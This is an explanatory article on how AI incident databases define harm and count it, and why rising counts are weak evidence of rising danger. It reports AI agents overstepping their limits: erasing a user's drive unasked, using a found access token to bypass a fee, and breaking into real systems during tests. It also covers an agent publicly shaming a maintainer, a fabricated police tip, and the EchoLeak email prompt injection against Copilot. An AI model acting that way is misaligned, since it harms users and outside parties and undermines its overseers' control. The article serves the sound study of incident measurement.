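# How harmful and unintended AI actions are defined and counted, and what the counts show about trends

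## What an incident count measures

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system helped cause harm. Several organisations now count such events, and people often cite the counts when arguing about how dangerous the technology is. In January, Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer. The article, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, gave as its first evidence that incident reports grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. On 29 August, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, added *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) to its incident monitor. The entry reported over 300 cases in July of AI systems escaping control, lying or ignoring instructions, nearly double June's total. A month later, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) published *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of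 thousands*, which attacked the US government for doing nothing about these incidents.

The counts may be accurate, but a rising count is weak evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous, because counts also grow when more people use AI and when more people report what it does. In Booth's article, Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, cautions that part of the rise is due to closer media scrutiny.

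### Who counts, and in what units

The best-known counts come from news reports. The AI Incident Database is a public archive of submissions checked by human editors. The OECD's monitor gathers news automatically and sorts it with language models. Other researchers collect what users post about their own AI systems. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared conversations in which an AI system seemed to deceive its user or defy instructions. Evaluators independent of the AI companies also keep catalogues, and the companies publish their own disclosures. A few laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, require companies to report certain serious incidents to the authorities. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification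 Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that none of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports.

These datasets differ in what they count. A report is one source document, such as a news article or a post. An incident record is a database's entry for one event and may draw on many reports. In October 2025, the AI Incident Database held 1,200 records built from 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Some databases also record near harm, a chain of events that would easily have caused harm if something outside the system had not stopped it. The OECD keeps a separate category for AI hazards, events in which an AI system could plausibly have led to harm but did not.

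Much of the recent alarm concerns AI agents, systems that take actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing files. Collections of agent cases often count unintended actions, even if they harmed no one. Whether an action is unintended depends on whose intentions are considered, since the developer who built the system, the operator who deployed it and the user who gave it the task can want different things.

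### The arithmetic of a count

Mengesha and colleagues observe that a raw count mixes at least three quantities: how much people use AI, how often a use ends in harm, and how readily anyone notices and reports the harm. As an equation:

recorded count = (exposure × harm rate × reporting rate) + duplicates and false entries

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as tasks, conversations or miles driven. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. Each dataset has its own reporting rate, which is the share of harmful events that end up in it.

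Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks one year and three million the next, while its developer halves the risk of each task and the public starts to take notice.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure (tasks) | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | × 3 |
| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | × 0.5 |
| Harmful events | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Reporting rate | 2% | 8% | × 4 |
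| Records | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

Records rise sixfold and total harm rises by half, but the risk per task falls by half. A headline about a sixfold surge in incidents would be accurate, but a reader who concluded that the agent had become more dangerous to use would be wrong. Records can also fall while the risk per task rises. If the number of tasks stays at a million but the harm rate doubles and the reporting rate drops from 2% to 0.5%, the expected number of records falls from two to one.

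Chance also affects counts this small. If harmful events occur independently, a dataset with an expected count of two per year will have no records in about one year in seven, and five or more in about one year in nineteen.

The last term in the equation can be large. The OECD's monitor groups articles about the same event within a rolling four-day window, so a case that returns to the news months later, when a family sues, may become a second record. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite narratives (stories or studies that describe a pattern or many cases but are entered in a database as one event), one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The "Record Surge" entry is a composite narrative because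 the monitor filed a story about more than 300 cases as a single incident. An article about a rising count can therefore add one incident to a count without adding any of the events it describes.

### From a deleted drive to a database entry

The reporting rate depends on six filters that, according to Mengesha and colleagues, an event has to pass before it becomes a record. A case from the collection by Shaffer Shane and colleagues illustrates each filter. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding environment, told its agent to clear the cache. The agent misread the instruction and, without asking for confirmation, ran a delete command at the root of the user's D: drive instead of in one project folder. The command erased the whole drive, including years of photographs and client work.

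The first filter is detection. An empty drive is hard to miss, but if the agent had deleted only one folder of old tax records, the user might have found out years later or never. The second filter is attribution, which means recognising the loss as a failure of the AI system. Coding agents often work under the user's own account, so a deletion can look like the user's mistake or a disk failure. The third filter is recording, which requires that some trace of the incident survives, such as a log of the agent's commands. If the log was stored on the erased drive, it would be lost too.

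Disclosure is the step at which the trace reaches someone who reports it. A hobbyist may post a screenshot the same evening, whereas a contractor who has just lost a client's files has good reason to keep quiet. Capture then depends on how the database looks for cases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected only posts on X that contained an image or a link to a shared conversation, so they would have missed a plain-text complaint, or the same screenshot posted on Reddit. The last step is scope, the database's definition of what belongs in it. Lost photographs are harm to property under the OECD's definition. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, however, were looking for AI systems that covertly pursue goals of their own, and they told the language model that scored their posts to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors. They included this case, but they could easily have excluded a misread instruction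 as a mundane error.

Each filter acts only on what the previous one let through, so the pass rates multiply. Six filters that each pass 52% of the events reaching them leave 2%, the reporting rate for the first year of the example above. If each passes 66%, about 8% get through. Small changes at each stage can therefore quadruple the reporting rate. For example, users may become a little quicker to suspect the agent and a little more willing to post, and the people who run the database may improve their search terms.

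Because the chances of passing each filter multiply, and a feature that helps an event past one filter tends to help it past the others, some kinds of harm are far more likely to be counted than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to pick up sudden, dramatic and novel events that are clearly caused by an AI system and affect English-speaking people with the means to complain. Their examples are a chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and a fatal autonomous vehicle crash that a regulator investigates. At the other extreme, they imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. None of the residents can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

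A reporting bias is a difference in reporting rate between kinds of event, places or periods. People who work with the news-based databases describe much the same biases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases over-represent AI companies and other actors that are large and English-speaking. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which draws 1,331 incidents involving children from three repositories, cautions that dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional harm rarely produce a single reportable event. It adds that in every case a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform speaks for the child. These warnings rest more on reasoning about how news works than on measurement, which is hard to avoid because the databases don't contain the unreported cases.

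Agent mishaps fall somewhere between the events most and least likely to make the news. They are often sudden and clearly caused by the system, but they are also technical and seldom kill anyone, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that news-based databases miss them for that reason. An agent erasing a drive, for example, may be unlikely to get news coverage but likely to be reported on X.

### Four claims inside one trend

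The claim that AI incidents are rising can mean that there are more records, more harm, a higher rate of harm, or more severe harm in the typical case. A rising count shows only that there are more records. To conclude that there is more harm, one also has to know how the reporting rate and the number of duplicates changed. Concluding that the rate of harm is higher requires a figure for exposure as well. Even a complete count of events can't show whether the typical harm is more severe, because that requires a measure of the damage in each case.

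Estimates of chatbot conversations about self-harm show the same pattern as the invented agent, with the number of harmful cases rising while the rate falls. Using proxies such as OpenAI's published figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US users seeking support over self-harm had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to a third. The estimates are rough, and their model gives only a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell.

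Database counts and business surveys can also disagree. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows the AI Incident Database's annual total rising from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, while the share of surveyed organisations that reported any AI incident stayed at 8%. The database's increase could still be real. Among the organisations that did report incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, so incidents may have increased within the same organisations.

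Shaffer Shane and colleagues judge most of the harms in their collection to be limited, minor or easy to reverse. Marcus likewise notes that most of the tens of thousands of incidents in his headline are not known to have caused real-world harm, so the word "toll" does not fit them well.

### When a bias cancels

An incomplete dataset can still give a good trend. Leaving duplicates and false entries aside, the ratio of two years' counts is the ratio of exposures, times the ratio of harm rates, times the ratio of reporting rates. If the reporting rate is the same in both years, it cancels out, however low it is. Had it stayed at 2% in the example, the records would have gone from two to three, matching the true rise in harm. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare periods, provided the method of measurement stays fixed. The ratio of counts then gives the trend in total harm,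 but finding the trend in the harm rate still requires data on exposure.

A changing reporting rate distorts comparisons of incident counts over time, and there are good reasons to expect the rate to change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, says that public attention grows with use, which brings in more reports, but that individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It also warns that companies' own figures reflect how much they invest in detection. The OECD says on its monitor's website that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Comparing incidents with all AI news helps account for changes in attention, but the volume of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used.

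Counts also depend on search effort, meaning how many sources people check for incidents and how closely. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 records from February to April 2026, when its editor searched Balkan news intensively for cases the database had missed. It added 148 from May to July, including a cluster from Kosovo (Atherton, 2026). The second batch is 36% larger, but both contain old events, so we can't tell from the difference whether AI did more harm in the later period. Sorting records by the date of the event helps, but counts for the latest months are then too low until late reports arrive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes to estimate that delay and correct for it, and to use Google search trends to separate bursts of attention from changes in risk.

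The overall reporting rate can change even if every filter stays the same, because the mix of harms can change. Suppose a dataset records 10% of dramatic harms and 1% of diffuse ones. A hundred harms split evenly between the two yield 5.5 records on average. If the next year's hundred harms are 80 dramatic and 20 diffuse, they yield 8.2 records, an increase of about 50% with no increase in the number of harms. A shift from chatbots that wear people down to agents that erase drives could have this effect, at least in a collection of user posts.

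The monthly count by Shaffer Shane and colleagues grew almost fivefold. They say the growth could reflect a greater propensity to misbehave, wider use of agents or more reporting of good evidence, which are the three factors in the product. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) uses a statistical bound to show that the larger the unreported fraction, the wider the range of true trends that fit the same data. For example, if an analyst sees two records in one year and twelve in a later year, and knows only that the reporting rate was between 1% and 10% in each, the true change in harm could be anything from a 40% fall to a sixtyfold rise.

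## What each scheme counts as harmful and as unintended

Interpreting a reporting rate requires knowing which events count as harmful, and the organisations that count AI incidents have decided this differently. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor count both intended and unintended harm. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts misbehaviour by AI systems, even when it hurts no one. So does the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the London think tank where Shaffer Shane and colleagues work. All four publish the results as counts of incidents.

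### Harm, near harm and hazards

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. The harm is "alleged" because the editors record claims from public sources without judging whether they are true. Harm includes injury, financial loss, psychological harm, damaged reputations and interference with civil liberties. The threshold is low enough that a court filing that a lawyer had to correct can qualify, as can a company's unjustified suspension of an account. Annoyance doesn't qualify, and neither does an outage, even one that thousands of users report, unless it has a serious consequence such as interrupting emergency care.

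Until 2022 the database had no way to record a risk that hadn't yet hurt anyone. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of reports that did not qualify as incidents but still showed where AI might do harm. At least nine of them concerned facial recognition that Israeli forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors were waiting for a known case in which the system had misidentified a Palestinian. They could instead have treated the system's existence as a violation of the rights to privacy and non-discrimination, but the database's definition requires that the harm depend on the AI system, and the people running the checkpoints might have done the same harm without it.

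The solution was a separate category of issues, which are alleged harms "yet to occur or be detected". The idea came from computer security, which distinguishes a flaw in software from an actual exposure of someone's data. In the post that announced the change, McGregor and colleagues give the example of research showing that slight alterations to street signs can fool machine-learning software. This was an issue because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. The new category didn't lower the number of incidents, since the editors had already been leaving such reports out of the count. The classification depends heavily on the people who write the reports, because in most cases, according to McGregor and colleagues, it depends on whether someone alleges that the event meets the stricter definition.

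The 2022 paper also introduced variants, which are events that share a system, causes and type of harm with a known incident. A variant takes the known incident's number plus a suffix, so a system that makes the same mistake a thousand times can count as one incident. Editors may open a new record when merging the events would hide something important.

The OECD draws its line at actual harm. Under the definitions in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an incident is an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four types of harm:

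- harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

If the event could plausibly lead to one of these but hasn't, it is a hazard. These definitions come from the OECD's 2024 policy paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, which leaves governments free to choose which incidents and hazards they deal with. Laws such as the EU's AI Act have their own definitions of a serious incident.

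The two schemes can classify the same case differently. If a scammer clones the voice of someone's relative and a bank employee steps in just before the victim transfers the money, Atherton and McGregor class this as near harm, which makes it an incident. Under the OECD's definitions it looks like a hazard, because nobody lost anything. The AI Incident Database's editors classed the checkpoint reports as issues rather than incidents, but the same facial recognition system could already be an OECD incident, because the OECD's list of harms includes human rights violations and its definition covers circumstances as well as events. Adding the OECD's hazards to its incidents wouldn't make its total comparable with the database's incident count, because a hazard requires only a plausible path to harm, and much of what the database files as issues meets that test.

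### Misbehaviour without harm

Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the system's developers or operators want. Their headline total covers a wider category, "scheming-related" behaviour, which is covert, misaligned or both, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction can qualify. A language model scored the posts for both harm and scheming, but only the scheming score decided whether a post counted as an incident.

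METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which AI agents took steps "clearly against the user's intention". METR describes the agents as acting deliberately, and scores each case for deception and for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. This focus on deliberate action makes the catalogue narrower than the quoted phrase suggests. The agent that erased a user's D: drive had misread an instruction, so it would probably fall outside the catalogue regardless of how much was lost. The AI Incident Database and the OECD could still count the loss as harm to property.

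| Scheme | What it counts | Harm needed? | Must the action be unintended? | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part | Yes, or near harm | No | Only if the effects reach the outside world |
| OECD monitor | Harm of four listed types, with hazards kept apart | For incidents, yes; for hazards, no | No | No rule against them |
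| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Behaviour that appears covert or misaligned | No | Usually, by the developer, operator or user | Left out |
| METR | Steps an agent took knowingly and clearly against the user's intention | No | Yes, by the user | Included, unless designed to provoke misbehaviour |

### Deliberate misuse in the harm counts

Many AI incidents may involve machines doing what somebody told them to, though headlines about rising incidents tend to suggest malfunctions. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to include harm "whether accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced". The OECD's definition doesn't mention intent, and its phrase "development, use or malfunction" covers use by criminals. Either dataset can therefore count a fraud committed with working deepfake software the same way as a chatbot malfunction.

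Subtracting misuse incidents from the total also doesn't give a count of unintended actions. Atherton and McGregor offer editors three ways of looking at an incident, as misuse, as a failure, or as a breach of security, and describe them as overlapping aids to analysis, so one incident can fit more than one. If an attacker manipulates a company's support chatbot into handing over a customer's account, the attacker has misused the chatbot, the chatbot has failed at its job, and the company has a security problem. Counting unintended actions requires going back through the records and coding each one.

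Early in the AI Incident Database's history, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classified 100 of its incidents as accidents, "deliberate or expected", or unclear. Two annotators classified each incident independently. An incident was an accident if the harm arose because the system did something unexpected, and "deliberate or expected" if the system behaved more or less as expected from the viewpoint of at least one party responsible for it. The database's *CSETv0* page lists 72 accidents, 4 deliberate or expected incidents, and 24 unclear ones.

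That question is about surprise, which isn't quite the same as intention. A lender may know that its scoring model will wrongly reject some good applicants and regret every case, but the rejections would still be "expected". The annotators also recorded causes, and attributed 45 of the 100 incidents at least partly to a mismatch between the system's behaviour and the true intentions of "its designer, operator, etc". An analyst could therefore describe either most of these incidents or fewer than half as unintended, depending on which field they use.

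The figures are also too old to describe the database today. The applications that the annotators tagged most often were decision support, self-driving cars and recommendation engines, so the sample can't show what share of current records involve scammers or agents acting against instructions.

### Whose intention

The support chatbot also shows how the word "unintended" can mislead. The attacker was the user and got what they asked for, but the company that operated the chatbot didn't want that outcome. The case doesn't qualify under METR's wording, because the chatbot didn't act against the user's intention. The AI Incident Database would record it, but its fields wouldn't show whose intention the chatbot had acted against, because the "deployer" field covers both the organisation that ran a system and the person who used it, including an attacker.

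Shaffer Shane and colleagues are less consistent about whose intentions matter. Their definition of misalignment refers to developers and deployers, their list of behaviours refers to users and company policy, and their first filter looked for AI acting "against user intent". The owner's wishes were central to the highest-scoring incident, in which an AI agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When the library's volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The owner later released the agent's instructions, which hadn't explicitly called for such behaviour, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues concluded that the agent had acted outside the deployer's intentions. That conclusion is reasonable, though the instructions show only that the owner hadn't asked for the post.

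A developer may object to an action that suits the user. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, worked around restrictions to reach data. In one case, during a researcher's statistics project at Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query the agency's database without paying the usual fee, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The query served the researcher's need for data, but Anthropic still classed the action as unintended. The agency presumably objected too, but it was neither user, operator nor developer. Definitions based on those parties' intentions leave out outsiders, who are covered only by the definitions based on harm.

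Even a single party's instructions can differ from its intentions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the open internet. Claude kept to its assigned exercises, and in some cases it tried to stop the task, but Anthropic still calls its actions misaligned. Anthropic also altered the transcript of one run, adding stronger evidence that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 then acknowledged this possibility far more often, but went ahead with the attack about as often as before. The four incidents would appear in a count of actions that the developer didn't want, but not in a count of disobeyed instructions.

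A transcript shows what the user typed, but not what they would have said if the agent had asked first, so an outside observer can check instructions much more easily than intentions. Counts of unintended actions therefore depend partly on guesses about what users wanted, and these guesses are easiest when an agent breaks an explicit rule. If users respond to bad news about agents by explicitly prohibiting more actions, more of the same behaviour will clearly be unintended, and a count like METR's could rise even though the agents act as before.

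### What happens when a safeguard works

The AI Incident Database counts an event as near harm only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm, so it usually doesn't count events where a built-in safeguard worked as designed. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously. The event is near harm if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

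The rule keeps the database from filling up with faults that products handled themselves. But it also makes the count depend on whether a person or the product stops a fault. Suppose a coding agent issues 100 destructive commands in a year that nobody asked for. Colleagues stop 40 of them in time, and the other 60 destroy files. All 100 events qualify. The next year the agent issues another 100, but the developer has added a check that blocks the 40 that colleagues would have caught. The agent destroys as many files as before, but the number of qualifying events falls from 100 to 60.

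Now suppose that the check is much better and the agent much worse. The agent issues 300 destructive commands, the check blocks 80% of them, and 60 get through. If colleagues still catch two in five of those, 24 are near harms and 36 destroy files. The number of qualifying events again falls from 100 to 60. This time harm also falls by 40%, but the count doesn't show that the agent tried to destroy files three times as often. METR and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience don't require harm, so they could in principle count the blocked attempts as well, if evidence of them surfaced and the agent appeared to know what it was doing. The same agent could then produce a falling trend in one dataset and a rising trend in another, even if both datasets were accurate.

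In CSET's early coding, 41 incidents had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. Near misses thus made up more than a quarter of the cases that the annotators could classify. If the share is still similar, the count could fall noticeably if products prevented the harm that bystanders now prevent.

The system's boundary is also hard to draw, because Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and organisational workflows. When a coding agent asks permission to delete a folder and the user refuses, the user might be an outside force that prevented harm, like the worker who cuts the robot's power. On the more natural reading, the request for permission is a built-in safeguard that worked as designed, so the event doesn't count. Editors could reasonably disagree about this, and agents ask for permission constantly.

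The rule for attacks is slightly different. A failed attempt to exploit an AI system can count as near harm if a real target was in credible danger and an outside intervention, a failed step or some independent circumstance prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to count every blocked probe. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly have led to harm, regardless of what prevented it, so a literal reading might include even the robot that switched itself off.

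### Tests and internal use

Much of what the public knows about misbehaving agents comes from tests and from inside AI companies. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude errors that stay inside testing or private drafting and have no consequences elsewhere. This exclusion does not cover a test that damages someone else's system. The OECD has no special rule for tests, and its definition explicitly covers harm from the development of AI as well as from its use.

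Shaffer Shane and colleagues look for scheming in the real world, so they remove cases from experiments, though they admit their classifier does this imperfectly. Their rules don't exclude cases from a developer's internal use of its own models, but they collect public posts, and employees may be reluctant to post about such cases.

METR's catalogue consists largely of material that Shaffer Shane and colleagues leave out or seldom see. Of its 44 cases, 18 come from METR's own tests of what models can do, and 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which the company publishes about new models. METR believes most of the cases it took from public documents occurred during real use. It leaves out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, which makes sense because a researcher could generate any number of incidents that way. But the count can still rise whenever METR runs more ordinary capability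 tests.

The tests described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) show how much these rules matter. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

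The schemes' rules, applied literally, give very different totals for those 43 runs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues would record none, because the runs were tests. The AI Incident Database could record one incident and treat the other eight runs as variants, if the causes and harms were similar enough. METR could list up to nine, if the model knew in each run that it was exceeding its scope.

### One false tip under each definition

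On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The tip, which Bot Mutiny quotes, included "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", but the page gave no description of the killer. The site's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account. The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

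The verdicts that follow are interpretations of the written rules, not decisions by the organisations that wrote them.

The tip seems to count as an incident under the AI Incident Database's definition, which includes near harm. It began in a test but reached a real police system. If something independent of Claude hadn't marked it as spam, a detective might have wasted time on an invented witness or begun to suspect an innocent person. But a public tip line presumably receives plenty of junk, and an editor who thought this message had little chance of reaching a detective could argue that it never came close to causing harm.

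The tip fits the OECD's definition of a hazard better than its definition of an incident, since none of the four listed harms seems to have occurred, but misleading a murder investigation could plausibly have led to one. Language models sort the monitor's entries by labelling news articles, and each event gets the label given to most of the articles about it. The police statement that Fortune quotes includes the words "real victims, grieving families", and articles that dwelt on the families' distress might lead the models to label the event an incident.

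Shaffer Shane and colleagues would exclude the tip because it came from a test. Even without that rule, the case would be doubtful. The text was plainly deceptive, but Anthropic believes Claude was producing example content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. Under the scoring instructions, doubtful cases count as mundane errors.

METR accepts incidents from tests, but its standard requires that the model knowingly took a step clearly against the user's intention. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". The fabricated homicide tip probably fails METR's standard because, although it was arguably destructive, it is harder to argue that the model knew it was clearly going against the user's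 intention.

Anthropic itself lists the tip as an unintended action, in the category of sensitive forms that Claude submitted "when it should not have". In October, Anthropic judged the action by what it would have wanted, which it hadn't stated in its July instructions. The disagreement with METR's standard isn't about whose intentions matter, because Anthropic was the developer, the operator and, in effect, the user.

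The schemes could also date the tip to different months. The AI Incident Database uses the date of the event when it can, which would be July. The OECD's monitor processes news events from the previous one to four days, so the tip would probably appear there in October, when the story broke.

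## Deciding whether the user, the model or the operator caused the harm

An event can be counted as an AI incident without anyone deciding how much of the harm the AI caused. An agent that causes harm by ignoring a clear instruction adds one to the total, and so does an agent that causes harm by following a careless one. Anyone who uses the total as evidence that agents are behaving worse has to separate these cases, but most incident records don't contain enough information to do that.

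### Two tests of involvement

Atherton and McGregor give editors of the AI Incident Database a "but-for" question. Would much the same harm probably have happened without the system's action, failure to act, output or the authority it was given? If so, the event doesn't belong in the database. If not, the system is "implicated", though it "need not be the sole or dominant cause". They warn that implicating a system doesn't prove that it had a technical defect or that its developer broke the law.

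The OECD's definition covers harm that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly". This is looser than the but-for test because it doesn't require a comparison with what would have happened without the system. Suppose a bank's fraud model recommends closing an honest customer's account, and a human reviewer who would have closed it anyway agrees. The model fails the but-for test, but an analyst could still argue that it led to the harm under the OECD's definition.

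Neither test determines how much of the harm each party caused. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention an agent that left its user's computer unusable. The user had written software that let a language model run commands, asked the agent to connect to a desktop machine on the network, and walked away. The agent then modified the machine's system, which the user hadn't intended.

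At least three things seem to have been necessary for the damage. The request didn't tell the agent to stop once it had connected, the software let it run commands while nobody was watching, and the model changed a system it had only been asked to reach. The computer would probably have survived if any one of these had been different, so the but-for test can't divide the damage among them. Editors apply that test only to the AI system, so a record of this event would show that the agent was implicated, but not that the instruction and the permissions would also have met the test.

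### Schemes that look for causes

Some researchers have tried to assign causes more precisely. The MIT AI Risk Repository has a causal taxonomy, which Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, summarise as three labels:

- the entity that brought about the risk: a human, an AI or something else
- whether that entity acted intentionally
- whether the risk arose before or after deployment

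MIT's AI Incident Tracker applies the taxonomy to records from the AI Incident Database. Unlike the but-for question, the taxonomy requires coders to choose which entity caused the harm, but its "human" label covers both users and operators. A coder who blamed the ruined computer on a human couldn't use that label to show whether the fault lay in the request or in the permissions.

CSET, which coded the database's early incidents, later proposed six mechanisms of harm. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are failures of the AI, failures of human oversight, and harm from how an organisation integrates a system into its setting. These categories come closer to separating the user, the model and the operator, but the ruined computer fits two of them, since the model made a bad decision and the user wasn't watching.

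Ezell and colleagues designed their framework for agents and treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes. System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from task to task, such as its training, standing instructions and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors include the task, the tools available and the information the agent comes across. Both can lead to "cognitive errors", meaning failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. They use the term to describe observable behaviour, without assuming that agents think like people.

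Ezell and colleagues list the records an investigator would need for each type of factor. The table applies their list to some common explanations.

| Possible cause | Type of factor | Records that could show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vague instruction | Contextual | The user's prompt |
| Excessive permissions | Contextual | The agent's tools, what each one allowed, and how the agent got access |
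| Malicious text in an email or webpage | Contextual | The outside content that the agent read |
| Faulty scaffolding | System | Logs from each component, and a history of changes |
| Flawed training | System | Documentation of training data and methods |
| Bad decision by the model | Cognitive | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

Ezell and colleagues say that news-based databases don't systematically contain any of these records. A news report can usually establish what happened and whose product was involved, and a user may publish part of a conversation, but the developer or operator keeps the full logs. Pittaras and McGregor had the same problem when they devised a way to label technical causes in the AI Incident Database, described in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022). A system's goal is nearly always public and its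 methods often are, but exact causes are "seldom known by outsiders", so Pittaras and McGregor rely on experts to infer the likely ones.

Researchers found a security flaw, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that caused Copilot to leak confidential data. Ezell and colleagues point out that Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for a trusted request, or may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The public advisories fit both explanations, but only the second would belong in a count of AI systems that knowingly did something wrong.

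Logs aren't always enough to identify the cause either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had full access to the system but could conclude only that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination. Logs may also be deleted or never stored. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage.

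### What coders have found in the records

Several studies have nonetheless coded causes or responsible parties from public records. Li and colleagues examined 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC, and allowed each incident to have several causes. Problems with how people used the system contributed to 301 incidents, or about 60%, and 198 incidents involved malicious use, largely deepfakes. Problems in development, such as a model inventing facts, contributed to 118, problems in design to 112, and problems in release to 9. Two coders worked independently on most of the data and settled every disagreement by discussion. Li and colleagues caution that public information often isn't enough to infer what caused the harm.

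An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harms were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative and older AI. This seems plausible, since a face-recognition system is of little use for impersonating a chief executive. If so, the share of incidents caused by malicious users will rise as more of the incidents in a database involve generative AI, even if people become no more malicious.

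*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a database of agent failures, gives almost the opposite picture. It assigns one causal role to each of 487 records. The agent acted in 380 of them, the AI was the target in 69, a person acted on its output in 36, and in two the source only elicited a response from the AI. Much of the contrast with Li and colleagues comes from the registry's entry rules, which exclude deepfakes and require a mechanism specific to agents, such as tool use. "Agent acted" also means only that the agent took the consequential step, not that it was at fault, so the label still applies when an attacker has hijacked the agent.

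Kumar and colleagues counted 380 records in which the agent acted, but they marked the causal role as debatable in 113 of all the records they labeled. The count would fall to 315 if none of the debatable records were treated as agent action, and rise to 428 if all of them were. A second reviewer checked every label but could see the first reviewer's choices, so the study has no measure of independent agreement. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

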